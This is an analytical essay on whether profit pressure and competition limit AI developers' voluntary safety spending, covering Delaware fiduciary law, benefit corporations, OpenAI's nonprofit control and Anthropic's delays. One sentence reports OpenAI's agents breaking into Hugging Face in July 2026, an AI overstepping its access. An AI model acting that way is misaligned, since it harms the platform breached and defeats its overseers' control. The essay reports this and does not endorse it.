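# Profit, Competition and Voluntary Safety Spending by AI Companies

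## The claim and what counts as safety spending

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. These models can write software and carry out long tasks on their own. They can also help attackers break into computer systems, and now and then one does something its developer didn't intend. To limit these risks, developers do safety work such as testing models for dangerous abilities, training them to refuse some requests, protecting them from theft and occasionally withholding one from release. No law sets a required amount for most of this work, and people have argued for years over whether companies that answer to shareholders and compete with one another will do enough of it voluntarily.

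A shareholder owns part of a company and gains when the company becomes worth more. Shareholders do not run the company, but they usually elect a board of directors, which can appoint and dismiss the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. The chief executive decides how long to test a model, so "answering to shareholders" means answering to them through the board.

The columnist Robert Armstrong put the critics' claim bluntly in *AI companies are just companies*, published in the Financial Times on 30 April 2026. Armstrong wrote that AI companies will maximise returns to shareholders up to the limits of the law, and that when profit conflicts with a company's internal principles, "profit will win every time". Armstrong thinks profit lines up with the common good in most cases, but that corporations pay for harm to outsiders only "when they are forced to". Five months later, Mills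 (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported for Axios that industry insiders doubted anyone could reconcile the race with safety. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Mills wrote that developers have to outpace competitors to earn a profit on that spending.

Others had said much the same before. The legal scholar Katharina Pistor (2024) wrote that the purpose of profit-seeking corporations "is financial returns, not human progress". Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had seen self-governance tried while on OpenAI's board, argued in The Economist that it could not withstand the pressure of profit, according to the summary in Best of AI's *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* (2024). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading developer, accepted much of this argument in *We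 Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), warning of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". By contrast, *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (Leung, 2019) argued that companies are better suited than governments to solve AI's collective problems and have the right incentives to do it.

### A strong version and a weak one

Critics often conflate two claims that need different evidence. The strong claim, Armstrong's "only when forced," is that developers will spend little or nothing on safety unless someone forces them. The weak claim is that they will spend something, possibly a lot, but less than the harm warrants. An economist would say that spending is high enough when one more dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm to everybody, not just to the company. Mills reported something closer to the weak claim, that the incentives for speed will always be greater.

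One clear case of a developer voluntarily paying for safety is enough to refute the strong version of the claim. It doesn't count against the weak version, which predicts such cases. If a factory owner filters half the smoke, that shows the owner is willing to buy filters, but not that filtering half is enough.

Reactions to Anthropic's announcements of November 2026, when the company delayed a model and moved staff to safety work, followed this pattern. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay announcing them a step in the right direction "but not far enough", because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, acknowledged that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost to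 itself but called its standard "woefully inadequate". Each position is internally consistent, and pointing to the delay does not answer either of them.

Refuting the weak version takes evidence that spending matches the harm, which requires an estimate of the harm. Such estimates vary widely, so two people can agree on how much developers spend and still disagree about the weak version. Gyges (2026) argues in *AI Isn't That Dangerous* that people can simply unplug today's AI, and that after one big incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, companies mostly monitor their systems "even without the law making them". On that view, present spending may be about right. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. At those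 odds, it is hard to name a safety budget that would be obviously too big.

### The argument in four premises

Pieced together from the people who make it, the case runs like this:

1. Directors must serve shareholders' returns.
2. Much safety work protects outsiders, who do not pay the developer for it.
3. Rivals take business from any developer that spends more or waits longer.
4. Reputation, talent and other private rewards for safety do not close the gap.

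So spending on safety falls short of what the harm warrants, unless someone compels it.

The premise about directors is a legal claim. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the Associated Press an example in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026). He said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to police the public square, Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties.

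Some of the best evidence for the premise about outsiders comes from a developer's own S-1, the document a US company files before first selling stock to the public. Anthropic warns in its S-1, as Nolan reported, that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the entire insurance industry can cover. A developer facing a loss that large would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone, and people who never bought its product or stock would bear the rest. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because an S-1 is meant to inform investors.

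The main testimony about rivalry comes from the developers' own staff. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary, according to Fortune (2026). One signatory from OpenAI, Leo Gao, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone stopped. The signatories know the industry from inside, but they also have a reason to believe that nobody can slow down alone, because that belief excuses them for not doing so.

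The fourth premise is the part of the argument most open to challenge. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) replies to it with a "Race to the Top". Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks each of these recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and reports that those companies then "become much more interested". Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and investors may too. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news that it was holding back, though one day's share price is weak evidence. Amodei considers these effects "very strong" but in the same passage calls the race to the bottom "very real". The premise is about the size of the reward, which can influence companies and still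 be too small.

The four premises support only the weak version. On these premises, *much* safety work protects outsiders, but not necessarily all of it, and private rewards that fail to close a gap may still narrow it. To defend the strong version, a critic must also assume that the private rewards are close to nil and that the convictions of the people in charge have no effect.

The argument can still hold without its first premise, however. Armstrong's column does not depend on a legal duty. Armstrong argues that investors will push overcautious executives aside, because they demand a high return and the industry will soon need more of their money to buy computing power. A board with complete legal freedom to spend on safety would still have owners who want profit. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared Google's parent Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation,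 with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose legal forms also commit them to a public benefit. Lévesque concluded that all three end up resolving tensions "in favor of financial interest", because training and running AI costs so much that they must keep raising funds. This is a judgement about conduct, not a measurement, but if it is right, the legal form does not drive the result.

In place of the legal duty, the claim rests on the assumption that whoever controls the developer wants profit or needs money from people who do. That assumption can also fail. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust with financially disinterested trustees generally elects a majority of the board, and a company formed by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally. Armstrong's prediction that displeased investors would sack Amodei does not fit that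 structure, although they could still sell their shares or refuse to provide more capital. There is also evidence of motives other than profit. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to a debate from October 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed, in which Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence.

Yet a developer with good intentions can still have reason to race. RogerDearnaley illustrated this with rough numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose nobody cares about money, and a developer's leaders think things will go well with 80% probability if they build the most powerful AI quickly, and with 60% probability if a rival does. They would then expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely.

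### Money, staff, computing power and delay

Safety spending means the money, staff and computing power a developer uses, and the delays it accepts, to reduce harm from its models. Much of it would not appear in a safety budget.

The money counted as safety spending includes revenue that a developer turns away. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan recounts that in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The lost business is a cost of the refusal, whatever one thinks of the dispute.

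Moving staff to safety work uses a company's resources even when the payroll stays the same. In November 2026, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from training and running new models to projects focused on alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The employees' salaries may not have changed, but the company gave up the progress they would have made in their old jobs.

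Computing power can be a form of safety spending too, because chips used for a week to test how a finished model behaves cannot train its successor or serve customers that week. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed an extreme version of this spending when he told Mills that the top companies should avoid putting their vast computing power toward improving models at all.

Delay is the most important form of safety spending in a race. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep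 up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. But a delay is a sacrifice only if the developer would otherwise have gone ahead. Archimedes, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have used the time and chips for their later training anyway, which outsiders cannot easily determine.

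Under this definition, whether work counts as safety spending depends on its purpose, and a lot of work has two purposes. Training a model to follow instructions serves both safety and sales, because a model that ignores instructions is dangerous and unsellable. It is sensible to exclude training meant to make the product more useful, and to count training meant to stop a model from deceiving people or helping with an attack. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a single team that studies the risks of AI models, trains the company's model Claude to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", and develops its persona as an assistant. A headcount for an "alignment team" therefore overstates safety spending by some unknown amount.

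Spending on security against theft is harder to divide between safety and commercial purposes. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Guarding them keeps a dangerous tool from criminals and hostile states, and also protects what may be the developer's most valuable asset. Amodei gave weight security as one of the two main reasons for the six-week delay. Weight security counts as safety spending because reducing harm is part of its purpose, but a company with no interest in anyone else's welfare would also spend a lot on it.

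Filters that block certain outputs count as safety spending if they protect the public as well as the brand. A filter that blocks help with a biological weapon counts, while one that stops a model from swearing does not, because it protects little besides the brand. Blocking dangerous requests can also drive customers away. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have become much more cautious, while open-source Chinese models will likely tell users whatever they want. She asked whether the American companies would "start to rethink some of those guardrails".

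A defender of the strong version of the claim can fairly say that securing model weights and filtering outputs to protect the brand prove little, since self-interest explains both. Spending counts as evidence against that version when it hurts the company, as a refused contract or a delay while rivals continue would.

### What makes spending voluntary

Spending is voluntary if no law, regulator or court required it at the time. Anthropic published its first safety policy voluntarily in 2023. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish such a document, so doing so is no longer voluntary there.

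Spending under threat of a law is harder to classify. Anthropic announced its delay when, as Lotz noted, the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and calls for restrictions on AI were growing. A LessWrong commenter noted that the six weeks would end close to the seating of a new Congress, and worried about a "fake out". The delay was voluntary under the definition, but someone might object that a company's good behavior while legislators are watching is little evidence of how companies behave without that pressure.

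This objection has some merit, but moving the line would create a bigger problem. Developers have faced possible regulation for years, and outsiders cannot see how much it influenced a given decision. If every such decision counted as forced, there would be almost no cases left to test the claim on. It is better to count only legally required decisions as forced, and to give a delay less weight as evidence when a bill is close to passing. In Anthropic's case, Amodei used the same essay to ask for legislation, and wanted states to remain free to go further than any federal law. A company hoping to prevent regulation would not normally do that, though one hoping to shape the rules might.

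Fear of lawsuits raises the same difficulty. Spending to avoid liability is voluntary until a court orders it, but the law partly motivates it. Optimists quoted by Mills rely on this pressure, and Armstrong wants more of it so that investors have a stake in safety. Amodei and Mowshowitz want to keep liability but doubt that it is enough without regulation. If fear of lawsuits already explains much of what developers spend on safety, then much of their voluntary spending is evidence for the critics' view that compulsion works.

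## Whether the law requires directors to put profit before safety

A US company follows the corporate law of the state where it incorporates, even if it does no business there, and most large US AI developers chose Delaware. Directors of a Delaware corporation have a fiduciary duty to act loyally and carefully for the corporation and its shareholders. Delaware's statute does not specify what loyalty requires, so judges have worked that out case by case, mostly in the Court of Chancery, the state's business court. The premise that directors must serve shareholders' returns therefore depends on how one reads a handful of rulings.

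### The case for a duty to seek profit

The most famous ruling is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), in which Michigan's Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Directors may choose how to pursue that end but may not replace it with another. In summer 1916 the Ford Motor Company had nearly $54 million in cash and bonds and could expect to earn another $60 million within a year. Henry Ford, who controlled the board, refused to pay special dividends. He wanted to build a second plant and a smelter, and to cut the price of cars from $440 to $360, which meant giving up at least $48 million in revenue. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. The judges gathered from Ford's testimony that he thought the company had made too much money and should share it with the public. The company had to pay out about $19 million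 in dividends.

People who cite the Ford case tend to leave out that the judges refused to stop the company's expansion, because they "are not business experts" and companies must often plan for a distant future. The judges also accepted incidental spending on other people, such as a hospital for employees. They objected to a general plan to benefit mankind at the shareholders' expense. On the usual reading, Ford would have won if he had kept quiet about his generosity and called the plan good business. Roe (2021), in *Dodge v. Ford*, doubts this. He argues that Ford did have a business reason, which was to strengthen a monopoly and split the profits with his workers, but that saying so openly would have endangered the strategy.

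Michigan law does not bind Delaware, but Delaware has a similar case about the classified-ads site craigslist. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010), craigslist had only three shareholders: its founder Craig Newmark, James Buckmaster and eBay. Newmark and Buckmaster held most of the shares and charged for very few ads. When eBay began to compete with them, they adopted a poison pill, a device that dilutes any investor whose holding passes a set size. In practice, it kept eBay from selling its stake as one block. They said they wanted to protect craigslist's culture of public service after their deaths. Chancellor William Chandler struck the pill down. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), he wrote that directors of a for-profit corporation must at least promote its value for the benefit of its shareholders.

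Chandler wrote that often-quoted sentence while applying a strict test that Delaware courts reserve for takeover defenses. For ordinary decisions, he wrote, the court will not question a rational judgment that charity, higher wages or a particular culture eventually helps shareholders. He also did not order craigslist to start charging for its ads.

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, has made the fullest argument that this duty exists, in *Corporate Power is Corporate Purpose II* (2017). Delaware law gives only shareholders the right to elect directors, vote on mergers and sue to enforce directors' duties, and Strine thinks it is wishful to read the law as if those rights didn't matter. On this view, directors may look after workers, customers or the environment as a means to shareholders' welfare, but never as an end. Strine himself, however, wants companies to have enforceable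 duties to people other than shareholders, and fears that pretending they already have them will delay efforts to create them.

James McRitchie, a shareholder in the AI developer Meta, sued its directors. He pointed out that most of Meta's investors also own shares in many other companies, so if Meta makes money by harming the rest of the economy, they can lose more on their other shares than they gain on Meta. He argued that the directors therefore had a duty to avoid such harm, and complained that the board boasted of $5 billion in safety spending when the company had spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021. The directors answered that Delaware law required them to manage Meta for its own value. The judge agreed and dismissed the suit, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that one company (Laster, 2024, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*).

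McRitchie's theory could have made companies pay attention to external harm, but Laster, drawing on the scholars Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, pointed out a flaw in it. Investors who own a whole industry also profit when its companies stop competing and raise their prices. Laster took external harm seriously but thought that regulation, rather than corporate law, could deal with it.

### The case against, and the business judgment rule

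The best-known critic of this view was the law professor Lynn Stout. In *Dodge v. Ford and the Proper Purpose of a Corporation* (2008), a debate with Jonathan Macey of Yale, she argued that no modern jurisdiction follows the rule people draw from the Ford case. She went on to claim in *The Myth of Maximizing Shareholder Value* that managers of public companies have "no enforceable legal duty" to maximize shareholder value, and that those who do so have chosen to.

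Stout (2015), in *Corporations Don't Have to Maximize Profits*, also relied on a remark by the US Supreme Court. In the Hobby Lobby case of 2014, the owners of a chain of craft stores objected on religious grounds to paying for some of their employees' contraceptives. The Court sided with the owners and observed that corporate law does not require companies "to pursue profit at the expense of everything else". The remark offers less support than it appears to, because the Court decided the case under a federal statute about religious freedom, and states, not the Supreme Court, decide what directors owe shareholders. Strine adds that one family controlled Hobby Lobby, so its board was doing what its shareholders wanted, while 13,000 full-time employees had no say. Investors in a large public company do not share a religion and have only the hope of a profit in common.

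Stout's better argument rests on the business judgment rule, under which courts presume that directors without a conflict of interest decided in good faith and on an informed basis. If a shareholder believes that a board has wasted money on safety, the claim belongs to the company, because the company lost the money. The shareholder therefore has to bring a derivative suit, which Open Casebook's *The Basics* describes as partly a suit to compel the corporation to sue. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so the shareholder must either ask the directors to sue themselves or give specific reasons why at least half of them could not consider the request impartially, and many suits end at this stage.

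A shareholder who gets past this must then overcome the presumption with facts suggesting that the directors had a personal stake in the decision, acted in bad faith or were grossly negligent in informing themselves. A bad result isn't enough to prove any of these. If the presumption holds, the court asks only whether the decision had some rational business purpose, and a board can nearly always name one for safety work, since accidents drive away customers and bring lawsuits. If the presumption fails, the directors must prove that the decision was fair to the company, which is much harder. Even then, a director who was merely careless usually pays no damages, because Delaware lets companies waive them for carelessness and most large ones do.

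This leniency is deliberate. Hamermesh and Strine (2017), in *Fiduciary Principles and Delaware Corporation Law*, explain that Delaware wants directors to "be creative, take chances, and make mistakes" as long as their interests match those of the people who elect them. If judges punished honest mistakes, boards would become timid. The rule also protects safety spending, though that was not its purpose.

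Stout and Strine disagree less than they seem to. Laster separates the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a court applies afterwards. Strine has the stronger argument about conduct, because Delaware's judges have repeatedly held that directors must aim at value for shareholders. Stout is mostly right about review, because a court will almost never catch a director who aims at something else and doesn't say so. The standard of review matters more for predicting what developers spend on safety, although a conscientious director may obey a duty that no court would enforce.

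The main exception is a sale of the company. Once a board has decided to sell for cash, it must get the best price it can. In 1985 the directors of the cosmetics company Revlon favored one bidder partly because it promised to support the value of notes that Revlon had issued, and the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had been disloyal to the shareholders. Stout accepted this exception. Under this rule, an ordinary corporation selling itself for cash could not accept a lower offer from a buyer that would be more careful with the company's models.

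Stavros Gadinis's example of Twitter, whose directors supposedly could not refuse Elon Musk's money, is close to this exception but overstates the law. Directors have a duty to get the best price only once the board decides to sell, and until then they may turn down an offer that they honestly think is too low. Their legal position would be weaker if they thought the price was excellent and refused it only because they disapproved of the buyer's plans.

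### The duty to watch for danger

Delaware law also imposes a duty that encourages safety. It comes from a shareholder lawsuit against the directors of Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million to settle charges that included illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote in 1996 that a board must make a good-faith effort to have a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. The Delaware Supreme Court later said that directors are liable if they never set up any such system, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignored it. Both count as bad faith, so neither the business judgment rule nor a waiver of damages protects them.

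Allen also called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law for a plaintiff to win on, and for two decades courts dismissed most of the suits that relied on it. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court revived one such suit, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, which a lower court had dismissed. Listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Strine wrote in the court's opinion that food safety was critical to a company that made only ice cream, and that the board itself had to try to monitor it.

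In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for airplane safety, the board did not discuss safety regularly, and after the first crash the directors treated it largely as a public relations problem. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the claim against the directors go ahead. They settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. None of it went to the families of the dead, because this duty protects the company and its shareholders. Outsiders benefit only if a board that hears about a danger acts on it.

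Neither case reached a trial. At that early stage a judge must assume the shareholders' factual allegations are true, so the rulings show what a plaintiff must allege, not that any director broke the law. Under these rulings, directors who set up a safety committee, read its reports and decide in good faith to spend very little have probably done enough.

The duty is even weaker where no law covers the danger. In 2009 the Court of Chancery refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for missing the risk in subprime mortgages, because misjudging a business risk differs from letting a company break the law. Regulators already had rules for ice cream and airplanes, but much of what worries people about AI has no such rules. California does require large developers to publish their safety policies, and a shareholder could cite that requirement. A board that never asks whether the company follows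 its own policy is probably more exposed to liability than it was in 2025. Executives may be exposed too, since Laster notes that officers owe oversight duties comparable to those of directors. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board.

### Three boards compared

Suppose an ordinary Delaware corporation has trained a model, and its board delays the release by six months for more testing. Rivals take some of its customers, the share price falls and a shareholder sues. The directors have no stake in competing companies. They heard from the testing team, asked what the delay would cost and recorded their reasons in the minutes. Those reasons could include one from Laster, who wrote that a company whose conduct makes it a pariah cannot create lasting value for its shareholders.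 The suit will almost certainly fail, even if the extra testing finds nothing. It would have a chance if several directors held large stakes in a rival, or if the board had approved the delay without asking any questions.

A second board orders the same delay but announces that it does not care about shareholders' value. It has spent no more than the first board but faces much more legal risk, because shareholders can rarely prove what directors intended, and this board has said so itself. A judge who followed *eBay v. Newmark* could find bad faith. The shareholder would still need a remedy, and a judge seems unlikely to order a company to release a model before it has finished testing. Damages, or an order canceling a takeover defense, are more plausible. If the company were a public benefit corporation, the board could openly cite public safety as a reason, but it would still have to weigh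 shareholders' returns against it.

The third board delays nothing and has no system for hearing about safety failures. Engineers find that the model helps attackers break into computers, and nobody tells the directors. After a large attack, the company pays heavy fines. Open Casebook explains that shareholders can inspect a company's records for a proper purpose. If the minutes contain no discussion of safety, the shareholders have some of the evidence they need for a case like the one against Boeing's directors. This board took the greatest legal risk of the three, and it could have avoided most of that risk at little cost by setting up a committee and a regular report. A six-month delay would have cost far more, and the duty of oversight would not have required one.

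### Pressure without a legal duty

Critics expect directors not to spend freely on safety even if the courts would let them, partly because directors can lose their seats. In startups, investors often sit on the board. Fan and Nguyen describe how venture capital firms ask for board seats when they invest, and how investors who control the board can influence the hiring and firing of senior managers. Investors with these powers can influence a company without suing its directors.

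Takeovers can push public companies the same way, at least in theory. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, sets out an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. In their model, a bidder offers a high price for a responsible company, planning to raise profits by making it less responsible. Each small shareholder might prefer that the company stay as it is, but sells because one holding won't decide the outcome. Boards expect such bids and cut back on responsible conduct first, so that no bidder can profit from doing the same. The model fits the largest developers poorly. Few buyers could afford them, and at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes with 13.6% of the equity, according to Laster.

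Pay in shares applies more widely. The plaintiff in the suit against Meta complained that executives received large grants of stock, and that even directors who did not work there had to own at least $750,000 of Meta stock. Someone whose wealth is mostly in one company's shares feels the cost of a delayed product right away. That person also has a reason to fear a disaster, but only up to a point, because a share's value can't fall below zero however many people the disaster hurts. *Amoral Drift* considers making some of the shares conditional on meeting safety goals. It explains that this is difficult because safety is hard to measure, and because such awards typically pay out after three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear.

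The need for capital may be the strongest of these pressures, and OpenAI's experience in November 2023 shows how it can affect a board that owes shareholders nothing. The company's nonprofit board, which had no duty to seek profit, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, as Fan and Nguyen recount, and five days after the dismissal Altman was on his way back. *Amoral Drift* points out that many employees held equity in OpenAI, and that investors had begun to pull out of a deal to buy some of that equity. The paper acknowledges that it is speculating about motives, and employees may simply have trusted Altman more than the board. Whatever their motives, the directors' legal freedom gave the board little protection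 against people whose labor, money and computers the company could not do without.

Directors may also think their legal duty is stricter than it is. Hart and Zingales think that many boards believe they must maximize shareholder value, and that this belief alone can push a company toward profit, even when no one is trying to buy it. The belief is also convenient, because an executive who would rather not pay for more testing can blame the shareholders.

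The first premise is therefore about half right. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation should aim at value for shareholders, and they take a real risk if they openly renounce that aim or sell the company for less cash to protect someone else. But the law lets them judge how much safety serves that aim, over what period and at what cost, and a board that keeps good records can spend heavily on safety with little legal risk. A chief executive who says the law does not let the company wait is almost always wrong, but pressure from investors may prevent it from waiting, which is enough for the critics' argument. The law also does not make a board spend enough on safety. As long as the directors keep themselves informed and the company obeys the law, they can leave outsiders exposed to a great deal of harm without breaching any duty to shareholders.

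## Whether benefit corporations, trusts and founder control protect safety spending

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected pressure from investors and tried to design companies that could withstand it. Both companies are now public benefit corporations, whose boards need not put returns first. A nonprofit appoints OpenAI's directors. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the board and the founders control most other votes. These arrangements all take power from ordinary shareholders but give it to different people with different duties.

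### What the benefit-corporation statute changes

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a benefit corporation's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's certificate names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The statute doesn't specify how much weight each must get, so a board can comply whether it cares mostly about the public or mostly about returns.

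A benefit corporation's charter lets directors say openly that they are protecting the public. It could matter most in a sale. In the ABC News story, Stavros Gadinis argued that if Twitter had been a benefit corporation, its directors could have considered what Elon Musk would do with the public square as well as what he would pay.

Courts review the balance very lightly. A director who is informed and has no conflict of interest satisfies the duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" the decision. This standard is close to the business judgment rule, and it protects a board whether it spends heavily on safety or almost nothing. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict. Unless the certificate says otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to strike the balance has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, so damages are unlikely.

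Only shareholders can sue over how a benefit corporation balances profit and public benefit, and they need at least 2% of the shares. If the shares trade on an exchange, $2 million worth is enough. When OpenAI became a benefit corporation in October 2025, it was unlisted and worth about $500 billion, so a plaintiff would have needed about $10 billion of its stock.

If criminals used a developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the board had never considered that danger, the hospital could not sue the directors for neglecting its interests. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's conduct affects them. The hospital could still sue the company for negligence, but the benefit charter would give it no additional claim. One argument for this limit is that advanced AI affects nearly everyone, so a board could otherwise be sued both by people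 who feared a model and by patients who hoped it would find them a drug. But the limit leaves enforcement to shareholders, who rarely sue over a company's excessive pursuit of profit. A charity could buy $2 million of stock in a listed developer in order to sue, though it would then have to overcome the lenient test.

A benefit corporation must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the standards for this report and need not publish it unless the company's own rules require it to. Few benefit corporations have listed their shares, and those that have, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. There is little record of how benefit corporations behave when their public benefit becomes expensive.

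A company can also drop its benefit corporation status. Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, but CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that it had given up the status by May 2024. In Delaware, the board and the holders of a majority of the voting stock can usually make this change, so the status lasts only as long as they want to keep it.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and the attorneys general

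OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled, and capped investors' profits. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan, because states supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in OpenAI's case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). People outside the company therefore had a representative with legal power, which the benefit-corporation statute does not give them.

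Both attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025 in return for commitments. The most important is that, on safety and security questions, the for-profit company's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders", under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). This is much stricter than the statute, which requires directors to balance those interests against others, but it does not require them to be cautious. A director who sincerely believes that humanity will be better off if OpenAI builds AGI first can follow the rule and still vote for a quick release.

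A Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board can order safeguards or stop a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the for-profit's board but can attend all its meetings. The nonprofit alone appoints the for-profit's directors, and the company needs the nonprofit's approval to change its mission. OpenAI must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to such a change or to a change of control. The attorney general cannot veto either change but could go to court. The nonprofit's board can also give up the special shares that the nonprofit's control depends on.

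Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, called the outcome a substantial improvement on that plan but weaker than the old structure. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) pointed out that the nonprofit and for-profit boards had the same members, with one exception at first and perhaps two after a year. The nonprofit's directors were therefore mostly supervising themselves. The attorneys general require directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties, and the for-profit's own compliance officer helps provide it. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked how it would keep the nonprofit independent, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

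The coalition also noted that other shareholders can remove for-profit directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. The rule about considering only the mission does not explicitly cover lobbying. The nonprofit also has a financial reason to favor speed. It received a 26% stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion, and will get more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worried that this could bias the safety committee's decisions about releases.

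Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. But the nonprofit's board had made one serious attempt to use its control.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit used their formal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board. Over the next few days, the board named two successive interim chief executives, while Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who followed him. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the employees' letter demanding that the board reverse it. Altman returned, and Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats,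 without any shareholder having to sue or vote. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman stayed on the board.

The episode is good evidence that legal control can fail, but weaker evidence that the pursuit of profit overrode safety concerns. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI, the firm concluded that the old board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The old directors had also told employees very little about their reasons. A board that stopped a particular release and published the test results behind its decision might have kept more employees' support.

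The crisis also started OpenAI's effort to restructure, as Audacy reported in *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The nonprofit's one attempt to use its greatest power thus failed and left it with less control over the business than before.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

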